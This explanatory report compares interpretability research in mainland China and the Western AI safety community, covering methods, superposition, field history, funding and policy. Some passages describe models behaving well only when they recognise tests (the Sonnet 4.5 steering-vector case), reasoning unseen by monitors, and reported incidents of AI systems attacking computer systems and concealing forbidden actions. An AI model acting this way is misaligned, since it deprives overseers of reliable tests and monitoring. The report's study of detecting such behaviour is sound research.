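# Interpretability research in China and in the Western AI safety community

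## What is interpretability research, and which communities are compared here?

Interpretability research studies how a trained AI model arrives at its outputs. Ordinary software seldom needs such research, because a programmer wrote each step and can read it back. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), the developers of a neural network design only the training process, and they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

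People in many countries now study those mechanisms. This report compares research done in mainland China with research by the Western AI safety community, meaning people at laboratories, nonprofits and universities in North America and Europe who study AI mainly to prevent severe harm from it. The two groups have different habits and interests, but they share most of their vocabulary, and one short example prompt is enough to introduce it.

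### Inside a language model

A language model given the words "The capital of France is" will very probably continue with "Paris". It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers in every list. After the last layer, the model converts the list for the final token, "is", into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

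A layer has two parts, attention and what is usually called the MLP. Attention carries information from one token to another. It consists of several attention heads, each of which computes how much weight to give the earlier tokens and copies information from them according to those weights. Without attention, no information about "France" could reach the position of "is", where the model makes its prediction. The MLP works on one token at a time. Its hidden units, called neurons, each compute a single number from the list they receive and add a fixed pattern back to the list in proportion to that number.

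A model's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever the prompt. Its activations are the numbers it computes in response to a particular prompt. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model and record its activations.

### Five kinds of question about one prompt

One way to investigate why the model answered "Paris" is attribution, which scores each input word by its contribution to the output. The crudest method is to blank out a word and measure how far the probability of "Paris" falls. It would presumably fall a lot without "France" and hardly at all without "The". But how much "France" matters depends on whether "capital" is also there, so attribution needs a rule for dividing credit between the two words. Shapley values, which come from game theory, are one way to divide it fairly.

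Attribution can treat the model as a closed box, though researchers also use it to score internal parts. Sharkey and colleagues associate it with asking why a model made a particular decision, rather than how it solves a whole class of problems. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) similarly distinguishes explainability ("why?") from interpretability ("how?"). Many researchers ignore this distinction, and this report uses "interpretability" for both.

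In probing, a researcher records the network's activations at "is" for several hundred prompts about different countries, then trains a small classifier to name the country from those activations alone. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present at that point in the network. But Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe detects a correlation, and later layers may not use the information it finds. Probing is also limited to concepts the researcher thought to look for.

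A related technique, the logit lens, needs no training. The researcher takes the list of numbers from a middle layer and applies the model's own final conversion step to it, to see which word scores highest at that point. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, did this with capital-city prompts on GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model with twelve layers. The name of the country became noticeable at layer 9, and the name of the capital overtook it at layer 10.

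In causal intervention, researchers change an activation and observe the output to learn what the model depends on. Lv and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average over 225 prompts about fifteen countries, so that the head no longer identified any one country. Two heads, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10, mattered most for the right answer. Both gave most of their attention weight to the country's name and copied it to the end of the sentence.

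That result shows which two parts matter, but not what the numbers inside them mean. Decomposition is the attempt to rewrite activations as a sum of features, patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the token "dog", from which a model may extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". For the France prompt, researchers would hope to find features like "France" and "capital city". The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that builds each sum from a few features in a large dictionary.

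*Circuit-Diff* (2026) gives examples of such features. It compares the features behind a model's answer before and after an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. Some of the features that disappeared had been most active on text about the Louvre and the Grand Palais, and one that appeared was most active on the word "Italy".

Circuits, the most ambitious of the five, are sets of connected internal parts that together carry out one behaviour. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit built from features as a directed graph that shows how each feature, and then the output, arose. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) traced a circuit for this prompt, using whole attention heads and MLPs as the parts. Early MLPs build up information at the position of "France". Later attention heads connect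 "is" back to "France" and extract the capital from it. Four of the seven heads involved were also part of the circuits for two other tasks.

Published accounts of how language models recall capitals do not fully agree. In *Circuit Component Reuse*, the attention heads retrieve the capital. In Lv and colleagues' account, they mostly retrieve the country, and a late MLP then turns "France" into "Paris". *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that the MLPs promote capitals and other cities in general, whichever country the prompt names. For a prompt about the capital of England, the MLPs promoted Budapest and Oslo most, and London was not in the top fifty words, so other parts of the model must favour the right city. Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the models, since one study worked mainly on a twelve-layer network and another on a network with more than twenty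 layers. A circuit is a finding about one model under one method of measurement, so it is risky to assume that language models in general recall capitals the same way.

A more basic reason for caution is that attribution, probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can all yield plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects such cases. Running the same analysis on an untrained network is therefore a sensible check for any of the five. The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons they made.

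### Superposition

Many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes decomposition harder than it would be if each neuron stood for one feature. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate superposition with two neurons and three features (the colours red, green and blue). The two activations can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, with the first neuron measured across and the second measured up. If each colour needs its own neuron, only two of the three fit. But if each colour is a direction on the sheet, all three fit as arrows 120 degrees apart. Pure red then sets the neurons to 1 and 0, green to −0.5 and about 0.87, and blue to −0.5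 and about −0.87. The first neuron therefore responds to all three colours, which would confuse anyone who studied it alone.

One can still read each colour by measuring how far the point lies along its arrow. When only red is present, red reads 1 and green and blue each read −0.5. These two false readings are interference, and they are removed by a filter common in neural networks, which sets negative numbers to zero. When red and green are both fully on, each reads 0.5 and blue reads −1, so the filter still picks out the right pair, but at half strength. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes the same tradeoff in general terms: the filtering suppresses small interference but also shrinks the true values.

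The scheme fails when three colours are on at once. A dark red and a medium salmon land on the same point, and white lands at the centre, as black does. If at most two colours appear together, each point can be read in only one way. So superposition works when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at a time. Language seems to suit it, because a model needs features for France, for chemical elements and for tax law, but few sentences involve all of them.

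Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn such arrangements. They gave a network two dimensions to store five features of unequal importance. When the features were almost always present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. They also warned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

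By late 2026 that doubt had become an open dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the American interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image model that supplied much of the early evidence. The argument about language models relies partly on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of that model's "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job.

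Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested a newer Qwen model. For each piece of text, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They concede that some neurons mix unrelated things. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so there may be too many neurons for a researcher to read even if each one can be read.

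Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the output rather than what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although these neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. If that holds generally, a concept like "Paris" is spread across many neurons, but a researcher with patience could find it without first training a sparse autoencoder. Toy models established that superposition can happen, and these results don't refute that. The dispute is over how much superposition large models contain, and therefore how necessary sparse autoencoders are.

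### Who counts as Chinese and who as Western

"China" and "the West" refer to places of work. Chinese interpretability research means work by people employed at institutions in mainland China, whatever their ethnicity, nationality or training. A researcher who grew up in Wuhan and works at a laboratory in San Francisco therefore belongs to the Western community. Returnees, who study or work abroad and then take a post in China, count as part of the Chinese community once they take that post, though they keep their methods and contacts from abroad.

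Work done in Hong Kong or Singapore belongs to neither group. Hong Kong is part of China but not of the mainland, and Singapore is a separate country, though its universities employ many researchers from China. Microsoft Research Asia belongs to an American company, but papers from its large Beijing site count as Chinese because they are sorted by place of work. Sorting by ownership would put them in the Western group, so any count of "Chinese papers" depends a little on this choice.

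Models and news move between China and the West more easily than jobs do. Goodfire's argument that neurons are readable relies on Chinese open-weight models, and 高 (2026) described it to Chinese readers within the month in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. According to the headline, 99% of neurons are clearly visible, but in Cammarata's essay that figure applies to the last layer of a retrained image model, not to language models.

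The author list of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* is a fair sample of the Western safety community. It includes people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire, Harvard and MIT, and nobody from a mainland Chinese institution. It also includes people from Tel Aviv and Melbourne, so "Western" is a loose label for a network of colleagues who are better defined by their purpose than by their location. For example, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the Anthropic team is working on monitoring for misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words, and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

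This community is only one part of Western interpretability. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, who work at a Polish university, describe a separate community in natural language processing, the study of computers and human language. Some of its members complained that newcomers from AI safety were rediscovering established methods and calling them "mechanistic", a word with at least four meanings in the literature. The two communities now overlap. For example, Hanna and colleagues, from the University of Amsterdam and Anthropic, published their circuit-finding software at a natural language processing workshop. Many other Western researchers explain medical or financial models and have no particular interest in catastrophic risk.

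Chinese work is just as varied. Some researchers build on game theory and attribution, some look for facts in particular neurons so they can edit those facts, and some train sparse autoencoders much as Western laboratories do.

The comparison is therefore uneven, because the Chinese group is defined only by location and the Western group by purpose as well. If the Western group turns out to care more about severe harm, that is partly true by definition. A difference between the groups may also have little to do with China and instead reflect how safety researchers differ from everyone else.

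## How did the Western AI safety community come to study the inside of models?

Mechanistic interpretability started with image models. Between March 2020 and April 2021, Chris Olah and other researchers at OpenAI published a series called the Circuits thread in Distill, an online machine learning journal. They studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and tried to work out from its weights what individual neurons did and how neurons in successive layers combined.

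In 2019, Olah and Nick Cammarata found a puzzling circuit in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons that responded to dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature wherever there was room, for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata recalls that the series used this circuit to introduce superposition.

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a short history of the field, reports that Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to set this work apart from saliency maps. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer, were then the usual way to explain image models, but researchers were increasingly sceptical of them.

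Several of the Circuits researchers then left for Anthropic, where they began a second series, the Transformer Circuits thread, in 2021. They switched from image models to language models and compared their task to reverse engineering a compiled program, in which a programmer recovers readable source code from machine instructions. An early success was the induction head, which helps a model continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", one attention head searches for an earlier "A", another attends to the token after it, and the model predicts "B".

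### The safety argument

The first paper of the new series, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), gave a reason for this work. It observed that developers and users were still discovering capabilities, some of them harmful, years after a model was trained. It suggested that reverse engineering might explain such problems, and perhaps anticipate those of future models. testingthewaters (2026) quotes the passage at length in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

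A more specific argument now motivates much of the community. It begins with the premise that a model might behave well for the wrong reasons. Training rewards a model for what it does, so a model that is honest only when it detects signs of a test could earn the same reward as one that is reliably honest.

The next premise is that testers may not be able to tell these two models apart by behaviour alone. They can only observe what a model does in tests, and the second model passes every test it recognises. More tests help only if some are realistic enough to fool it.

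The last premise is that researchers might be able to tell the two models apart by their internals. If two models would ever respond differently to the same input, their computations must differ somewhere, almost as a matter of logic. Whether researchers can find and recognise that difference among billions of numbers is an empirical question, and most of the disagreement about the value of interpretability is over it.

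*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had also become much better at recognising tests, so Lindsey's team at Anthropic looked for a pattern in the activations that went with being tested. They took the difference between the activations on two contrasting prompts as a "steering vector" and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in roughly 8% of cases.

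So the behavioural result was misleading, as a fairly crude operation on the model's internals showed. But the 8% figure needs some care. Nanda and colleagues point out that altering activations can have side effects, so it is hard to verify that such a change in behaviour comes from suppressing test awareness.

The US defence research agency DARPA wanted explanations for a different reason. Its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, was meant for people such as intelligence analysts, who must decide whether to rely on a machine's recommendation. It addressed the danger of misplaced trust in a fallible tool, which exists even if the tool acts the same whether or not it is observed. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give a similar motive for explainable AI as a whole, with law and medicine as the main examples.

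That older field was also far larger, at least by number of indexed publications. In the Web of Science database, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 960 publications on "interpretable machine learning" for 2024, up from 4 in 2014. When they searched for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning", they found 23 for 2024. They warn that such searches miss a lot of work, because some papers don't use the term and much of the research appeared on blogs and forums that the databases don't index.

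### Forums, fellowships and grants

Saphra and Wiegreffe report that until mid-2023, people in the mechanistic community shared most of their research on blogs and on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invite-only workshops. They rarely published in academic venues. Some avoided it on principle because they believed that publication would help others build more dangerous systems. Others argued for more contact with academics.

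Many of the newcomers had no background in language processing, and some had none in machine learning. They had been drawn in by arguments that language models posed an existential risk. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which has placed newcomers with established researchers since 2021, was an important way into the field. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) advertised one such place with Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. The fellowship was full-time and included a stipend and help with housing. Many earlier scholars had arrived with no research experience.

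Philanthropists paid for a good part of this research. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good, gave millions of dollars in interpretability grants. They name Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among the funders. The grants let people enter the field without first finding a university supervisor. The funders already cared about catastrophic risk, and this probably affected which questions people worked on.

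The community is still small. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, in *Reverse engineering*, estimated that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers worked on that approach in 2025. In a group this small, competitors can divide up the work. Lin describes a joint project by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research on transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to reproduce what one part of a model computes. Four of the teams split the work of building and testing eleven types of transcoder.

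Some of the early informality has survived. In its *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Anyone who knows where to find such notes can read them, whereas the Slack groups and invite-only workshops were never open to everyone.

### The quarrel with language-processing researchers

When the Circuits researchers turned to language in 2021, researchers in natural language processing had already been publishing work on the same problem since 2016. They held BlackboxNLP, the first workshop on analyzing neural networks for language, in 2018, and by 2020 the field's main conference had a track for the subject. They had trained probes, mapped attention, tried to identify what single neurons did and debated whether correlations proved anything.

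Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the missed connection partly to the habits of machine learning at the time. At a leading machine-learning conference in 2020, more than three times as many papers referred to the main computer vision conference as to any of the language-processing conferences. For someone who came from vision, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, so studying internal mechanisms was new, while in language processing it continued existing work. Each side also overlooked the other's venues. Many language-processing researchers did not know that a second community was growing on forums they didn't read, and the forum users may have mistaken their absence for a lack of interest.

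The complaints started when mechanistic researchers began submitting to academic conferences in 2023. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, wrote that one prominent paper had failed to engage with about five years of relevant work. Saphra and Wiegreffe are on the language-processing side of this dispute, and much of their evidence comes from social media posts, where irritation is common. But some of the cases are easy to check. In activation patching, a form of causal intervention, researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another. Nanda attributed the technique to a 2022 paper on editing facts in a popular guide he wrote that year, but two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

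The language-processing researchers had also learned some lessons that the newcomers later had to learn for themselves. By 2019 they knew that a badly designed probe could seem to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network. Méloux and colleagues were still collecting failures of this kind in 2025.

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings that the word "mechanistic" acquired during these years. In the narrow technical sense, a study is mechanistic only if it uses causal methods to establish how steps inside the model turn input into output. In the broad technical sense, any study of a model's weights or activations qualifies. The narrow cultural sense covers work by the community that grew out of the Circuits thread, and the broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research. If a linguist in 2018 had trained a probe to find singular and plural nouns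 in a network's activations, the work would be mechanistic in both broad senses but neither narrow one.

The narrow cultural definition of "mechanistic" sorts papers by who wrote them, which produces odd results. In his guide, Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic but not the paper he credited with the technique. Most Chinese work would probably also fall outside the field under this definition, no matter how similar its methods are.

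The two Western groups worked separately for years, even though they wrote in the same language, had access to each other's papers and in many cases worked in the same country. Different venues, funders and motives were enough to keep them apart. If Chinese and Western researchers turn out to ignore each other's work, language and politics are possible explanations, but not necessarily the main ones.

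The two communities also began to reconnect fairly quickly. By 2024, mechanistic interpretability workshops regularly invited established language-processing researchers to speak, and many of those researchers had begun calling their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the attractions of the label included students, grants and free pizza.

### Amodei's essay and the lead over China

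In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the field's most prominent political statement, an essay called "The Urgency of Interpretability". He argued that people could not stop the progress of AI but could still steer it, and that they had to understand the systems to do so. He thought that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He hoped researchers would eventually be able to examine a model much as doctors examine a brain with an MRI, and he set a goal for Anthropic to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

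Amodei asked more researchers to work on interpretability and other companies to invest in it. He asked governments for light rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and for controls on the export of advanced chips to China. He already supported these controls because he wanted democracies to stay ahead of autocracies in AI. He now added that if democracies had a clear lead, they could use part of it to get interpretability working before they built the most powerful systems. He believed that well-enforced controls could provide a lead of one or two years, and that this might decide whether interpretability was ready in time.

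The argument assumes that the leading companies would use their lead to slow down, even though they also compete with each other. It also assumes that interpretability mainly lacks time, so that an extra year or two would make it reliable. The essay does not establish either assumption. Amodei also runs a company that competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the controls in any case. None of this shows that he is wrong. But the best-known appeal for interpretability treats China as a rival against whom the West must gain time, and its plan does not include the possibility that Chinese researchers might do some of the work.

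The following month, Nanda took a more modest view of the science in a post titled "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI". He expected interpretability to be one useful safeguard among several and doubted that any current approach would give high confidence that a model was safe.

### Changes of direction in 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2025, Nanda's team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues announced that they had switched to "pragmatic interpretability", which means choosing a concrete safety problem and using whatever method solves it.

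Sparse autoencoders were a large part of the reason. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, hoping they would make any activation readable. It measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild the original activations from a few features. The scores improved, but nobody could tell from a score how well they understood the model. Tests on practical tasks were more informative. For example, the team had predicted that a classifier built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

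They list other obstacles to full reverse engineering. One is self-repair. When researchers disable part of the network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment does not show clearly what the disabled part did. Another is that current models reason at length, use tools and act over many steps, while most techniques are suited to studying a single prediction.

Researchers using the new method start from a distant goal and look for a task on today's models that can stand in for it. For instance, to test whether researchers can uncover a model's hidden aims, one team can train a model to have a secret goal and ask a second team to find it. Nanda and colleagues advise trying the simplest tools first. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, sparse autoencoders did no better than the steering vector. Nanda and colleagues also allow open-ended exploration, but aim to limit it to about two weeks before looking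 for a task that can validate the results.

They admit that this is no longer mechanistic interpretability in the classic sense, but say the name does not matter to them. They regard reverse engineering as one bet among several and do not want everyone to abandon it. They are impatient partly because they give substantial probability to artificial general intelligence within two to five years, and they particularly value work that will be useful by then. A researcher who expects it to take thirty years could accept all their evidence and still choose differently.

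In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, challenged the pessimism. He argued that if single neurons are mostly readable, the field made a mistake when it began training sparse autoencoders, and reverse engineering may be more feasible than Nanda's team believed. Cammarata now thinks that he and Olah misinterpreted the car and dog circuit. Nothing later in the network recovers the car information from the dog neurons, and to his knowledge no one has published another circuit with the same structure.

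He attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's new uses grow out of its old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to unrelated things.

In 2023, by contrast, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models may explain much of the difference, but Cammarata acknowledges that the estimates also depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. testingthewaters adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results hold for models with unpublished designs.

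The Information (2026) reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

Nanda's team would judge the neuron approach by its usefulness. Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some early evidence on this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which used neurons in open-weight models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. That is a respectable result, since neurons need no extra training, but it doesn't show that readable parts make better safety tools.

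Anthropic's team, the direct successor of the Circuits thread, has also moved towards more immediate goals. For example, in May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) described a way to translate activations into ordinary text. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The method produces explanations without identifying any circuit. Training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the team used other methods to check its findings, which included cases where a Claude model seemed to recognise a test without saying so.

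In December 2026 Lindsey confirmed that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year, from fully explaining neural networks to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The shift was partly a response to a series of incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators needed to know what had driven those decisions.

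Lindsey's other main reason concerns the premise that behaviour may not reveal enough. Developers have relied heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this trend continues, developers may have to inspect activations for tasks where reading the output is still enough today.

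## Who does interpretability research in China, and why?

Most interpretability research in mainland China takes place in universities, where professors and their students work under the usual academic demands, such as finishing theses and winning state grants. China has few equivalents of the forums, fellowships and charitable grants that brought many Westerners into the field.

Two of the best-known groups work in Shanghai. At Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Quanshi Zhang's group studies whether a network's output can be broken down into contributions from small sets of inputs, and what those contributions show about how well the network performs on new data. At Fudan University, Xipeng Qiu's group looks for features and circuits in language models, and does much of this work with the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a newer research institute. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory treats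 interpretability as one part of a wider safety programme. Its researchers have studied, for example, when during training a model begins to represent properties like truthfulness.

Researchers at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou study where models store facts and how to change one fact without damaging others. Alibaba is also based there, and its Qwen team trains sparse autoencoders on its own models to see whether the resulting features help in developing those models.

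The Beijing groups have mostly studied models' facts, skills and beliefs. Researchers at Tsinghua University have looked for neurons tied to particular skills and to safe behaviour, and those at Peking University have looked for neurons that express particular facts. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation study what happens inside a model when the prompt contradicts something it learned in training.

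This work has four motives: scientific curiosity, the state's wish for AI that people can explain and control, building better models, and preventing severe harm. Most projects probably serve more than one. Grant documents are the best available evidence of these motives, but they record what funders want, and applicants everywhere learn to describe their interests to match.

### What the state wants from explainable AI

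As early as 2017, the State Council's plan for a new generation of AI called for machine-learning theory that would produce highly explainable AI that generalises well. The plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030.

China's Ministry of Science and Technology funds research projects under that plan. Its 2020 draft guide for applicants, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020 年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, lists poor explainability among the inherent limits of neural networks, along with their need for labelled examples, fragility and high energy use. In the final version, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020年度项目申报指南*, the ministry budgeted 560 million yuan for 22 research tasks. These ranged from theory to chips and industrial applications, so explainability can have received only a small part of the money.

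The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the main state funder of basic research, invited researchers in 2020 to overcome the explainability "bottleneck" with ideas from the study of complex systems. Its call for proposals, *2020年度国家自然科学基金指南引导类原创探索*, suggested applying these ideas to national priorities such as the clean use of coal and oil.

In 2021 NSFC approved a major research plan on explainable and generalisable next-generation AI methods (可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法). In *国家自然科学基金委员会交叉科学部成立、发展与展望*, 戴, 张 and colleagues (2023) present the plan as an early success of NSFC's new interdisciplinary department, where several of them work. The plan is still running, and projects selected in 2026 will last until the end of 2029.

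Its aims have hardly changed. In the guide for the 2022 round, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南*, NSFC promises to end the "black-box" state of deep learning and sets three core problems: working out the basic principles of deep learning, building new methods that are accurate and explainable without masses of labelled data, and applying those methods in the sciences.

The guides also give a political purpose: to support China's position in international competition over science and technology. Georgetown University's English translations describe that position as "leading" in NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the “Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects”* (2023) and "dominant" in NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025). Amodei's essay treated interpretability as part of the same competition, from an American perspective.

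The programme's funding is modest. Multiplying the planned number of projects by the planned grants gives about 34 to 44 million yuan for the 2022 round, 48 to 60 million (roughly $7 million to $8 million) for 2025, and only 22 to 30 million, spread over three years, for 2026. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) puts NSFC's science fund for 2026 at 41.86 billion yuan, so the programme's new grants that year are less than 0.1% of the fund.

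The annual guides do not give the programme's total budget. For a rough comparison, the same department later asked for ideas for another major research plan and set its budget at 200 million yuan for 2027 to 2034, in NSFC's *关于征集 2026 年度交叉科学部重大类型项目拟立项领域建议的通告* (2025).

Even these figures overstate what the programme spends on interpretability. The translators note that 可解释 can mean either "explainable" or "interpretable", but much of the programme is about building different models rather than explaining existing ones. In the 2022 guide, NSFC proposes overcoming the opacity of neural networks by combining machine learning with symbolic computing, which works with explicit facts and rules. A person can directly read a symbolic rule that a capital city lies inside its country, while finding that rule in a language model's weights takes a good deal of work.

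This idea was already established at Tsinghua. In 2019 the university said it would expand its basic research on what it called "third-generation AI", partly to make models more trustworthy and harder to misuse, China Daily reported. Zhang Bo, who directed its AI institute, said the first generation relied on researchers' own knowledge and clear logical rules, and the second on machine learning from data. The third generation was to combine the two.

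The programme has also moved towards using AI in science. The guide for the latest round, NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南* (2026), lists eleven research directions. They include designing fusion reactors, diagnosing disease from tissue samples and developing aircraft engines. Only one is mainly about why neural networks behave as they do.

The guides also cover safety, but rarely the risks that worry the Western safety community. The 2022 round had a topic on safe and reliable AI, which covered privacy, poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and inputs designed to fool a model. None of the research directions for 2022, 2023, 2025 or 2026 concerns models that deceive their developers or escape human control.

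Chinese regulators want explanations for other purposes. The rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 require providers to publish the basic principles and main workings of their services, but only encourage them to make their rules for ranking and recommending content more explainable. A video app can do much to meet these demands by telling users that it takes their viewing history into account, without examining the neurons in its model.

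The AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document from the national standards committee TC260, is closer to the concerns of interpretability researchers. Its first version, from September 2024, listed poor explainability among the risks inherent in AI. If people cannot tell how a model reached an output, they may not be able to fix a fault quickly or work out who is responsible for it. The framework therefore asked for steady improvement in explainability, but it set no standard for how good an explanation must be.

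TC260 published a second version in September 2025, with more attention to loss of control, and version 3.0 in September 2026. Concordia AI noted in *AI Safety in China* that version 3.0 appeared shortly before a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. Concordia AI is a Beijing-based social enterprise that follows Chinese safety research and policy for an international audience.

Senior officials have also linked interpretability to human control. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) describes an interview at that year's main political gathering in which the foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke of ensuring that AI is safe, including by keeping it under human control and making it more interpretable and predictable. The state therefore does want interpretability, but mostly as a property that models should have. This gives researchers a respectable reason to study the inside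 of a model, but it doesn't oblige anyone to fund that approach.

### Curiosity and better models

Much of the work can be explained without policy, by scientists' curiosity about the strange behaviour of neural networks. In its 2025 guide, NSFC asks for research on puzzles that Western researchers also study. One is grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples starts to handle new ones correctly after a long delay. Others are how large models reason in several steps, and how they learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights.

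In a Peking University study described by Concordia AI, researchers trained simple probes on the activations of language models and used them to read the models' "belief status". They suggested that the models had some theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe. The result matters for safety because a model that can track what people believe is better able to deceive them, but a cognitive scientist might have run the same experiment out of scientific curiosity.

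Curiosity and engineering are hard to separate in the grant guides, because projects often start with an explanation and are expected to end with a product. For example, under the direction on neural network behaviour in NSFC's 2026 guide, researchers must explain scaling laws (the regular way models improve as they grow), why training sometimes becomes unstable, and why networks tend to memorise rather than reason. They must then use the results to advise on training large models, and design a new architecture that beats the standard one after training on at least 30 billion tokens. NSFC offers 3 to 5 million yuan for a project of this type.

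Such work could save money, because developers might need fewer expensive trial runs if researchers understood what a network learns at each stage of training. In its 2024 funding call, *“数据科学与人工智能前沿探索”专项项目申请指南*, NSFC listed the high cost of training and running models among the weaknesses of Chinese AI and warned against blind competition over computing power. The foundation wanted more efficient methods and a "reliable and controllable" framework for safety.

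Knowledge editing is equally practical. A company would like to correct an outdated fact without retraining its model, whether or not it worries about catastrophic risk. Motives are similarly mixed in the Western community, where Goodfire, for example, is a company that sells products. But China has no obvious counterpart to the Western funders who worry mainly about catastrophe.

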